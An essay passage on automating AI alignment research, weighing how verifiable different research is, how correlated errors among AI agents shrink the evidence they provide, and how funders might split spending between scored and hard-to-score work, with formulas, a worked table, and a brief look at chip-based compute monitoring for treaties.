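Carlsmith's categories depend on how people can check the work, and difficult thinking can occur in any of them. He counts Einstein's theory of relativity as normal science, even though it was a great conceptual advance, because mathematics and experiments could test it. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, one reader objected that such checks don't solve the problem of omissions. If an AI system points out a missing idea in a paper, a person can usually check that it is right, but nobody can easily confirm a claim that nothing is missing. Carlsmith replied that research on making AI more capable faces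 much the same difficulty.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that even well-scored alignment research ends in judgements that are hard to check. Someone has to decide whether tests on today's models say anything about a more powerful one, and how much confidence many results justify together. AI agents that share training data may make the same mistakes, so their results are not independent. A standard formula shows how much this can matter:

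equivalent number of independent results = n / (1 + (n − 1)·r)

Here n is the number of results and r is the correlation between their errors. If r is 0.2, 100 experiments provide as much evidence as about 4.8 independent ones, and 1,000 provide as much as about 5.0. Making experiments easier to run would then add almost nothing, but a person who found a different way to test the same claim would add much more.

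Carlsmith is more hopeful that automated experiments could improve people's judgement. For example, researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and measure whether AI assistance helps people find them. This would turn part of a hard-to-score problem into one that agents can work on. But assistance that helps people find planted mistakes might not help them find mistakes nobody has thought of.

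### Moving people or spending more

One conclusion is that people should move to work that is hard to score. This assumes that agents can do most of the scored research, that they remain poor at the rest, and that skilled people are scarce. Wen, Qiu and colleagues support the last assumption in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, where they write that alignment has far more promising research directions than people to pursue them. A researcher who spends a month improving a benchmark score that agents could improve in two days could have spent that month on something else.

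The opposite conclusion is that funders should spend more on measurable work, because each dollar now buys more of it. This assumes that better scores lower the risk and that there are still plenty of useful problems that can be scored.

The two conclusions are compatible if the money pays for computing and the people do something else. They conflict when one budget has to cover both. Suppose a funder splits its money evenly between scored and unscored research, because an extra dollar does equal good in each, and agents then make only the scored research cheaper. The best new split is:

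scored spending / unscored spending = v^(1/k) × c^((k − 1)/k)

In the formula, c is the new cost of scored research as a fraction of the old cost, and k is how quickly extra research loses value. Doubling the amount of research divides the value of the next piece by 2 to the power k. The formula assumes k is the same for both kinds of research. v is 1 if scored research is as valuable as the funder thought, and lower if it is less valuable. The table uses invented values of k and a tenfold fall in cost.

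| k | Fall in the value of the next piece when research doubles | Best share for scored research | Best share if scored research is worth half as much as expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29% | 91% | 71% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 33% |
| 2 | 75% | 24% | 18% |

If the value of additional research falls slowly as more is done, the funder should put most of its money into scored work, even if that work is worth half what the funder expected. If the value falls quickly, the funder should move money out of scored work, but when v is 1 it would still get nearly five times as much scored work as before.

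The value of further work on a single known fault probably falls quickly, since a method that closes 96% of the gap leaves little room for improvement. Across the whole field, it may fall slowly if people keep finding new faults and building tests for them. That takes human judgement; Chen and colleagues inspected about 25 questions and 25 model answers by hand before accepting each benchmark. The cost may also fall by much less than tenfold on harder problems. Some faults may appear only when a model works for days, so an agent could not try hundreds of fixes in a weekend.

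The scores may also miss the important problems, as earlier failures of safety benchmarks suggest. A commenter on the LessWrong post of *Automated alignment is harder than you think* compared this to aviation in the 1980s and 1990s, when aircraft flew into the ground while their autopilots did exactly what the specification required. The commenter says it took outside specialists in human behaviour to recognise that meeting the specification was the wrong test of safety. If AI safety has a similar blind spot, more agents working on the existing tests will not find it, and funders should pay people to question the tests.

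### Help with judgement and institutions

The case for moving people also weakens if AI systems become good at research that is hard to score. If they made both kinds of research ten times cheaper, the funder's best split would return to even in every row of the table where v is 1. In 2025 Carlsmith already found leading models better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates. The reviews in the study by Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI systems can notice weaknesses in research. But both papers were poor, so the study couldn't show whether the reviewers would have recognised a good one.

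Some institutional and epistemic work may be easier to automate than conceptual alignment research. Carlsmith thinks people can more easily evaluate AI systems' work on forecasting, cybersecurity and devices built into chips to monitor computing. Engineers could attack such a device to see whether it fails, and an AI agent could use the results to improve it.

But a treaty that relied on the device would also need rival governments to trust the device. An agent could draft the inspection rules and predict objections, but officials would still have to negotiate the terms and defend them at home. If agents cut the design time from two years to two months and the negotiations still took five years, the whole project would take about a quarter less time. More money for design would then do little to speed up the treaty, and experienced negotiators could do much more.
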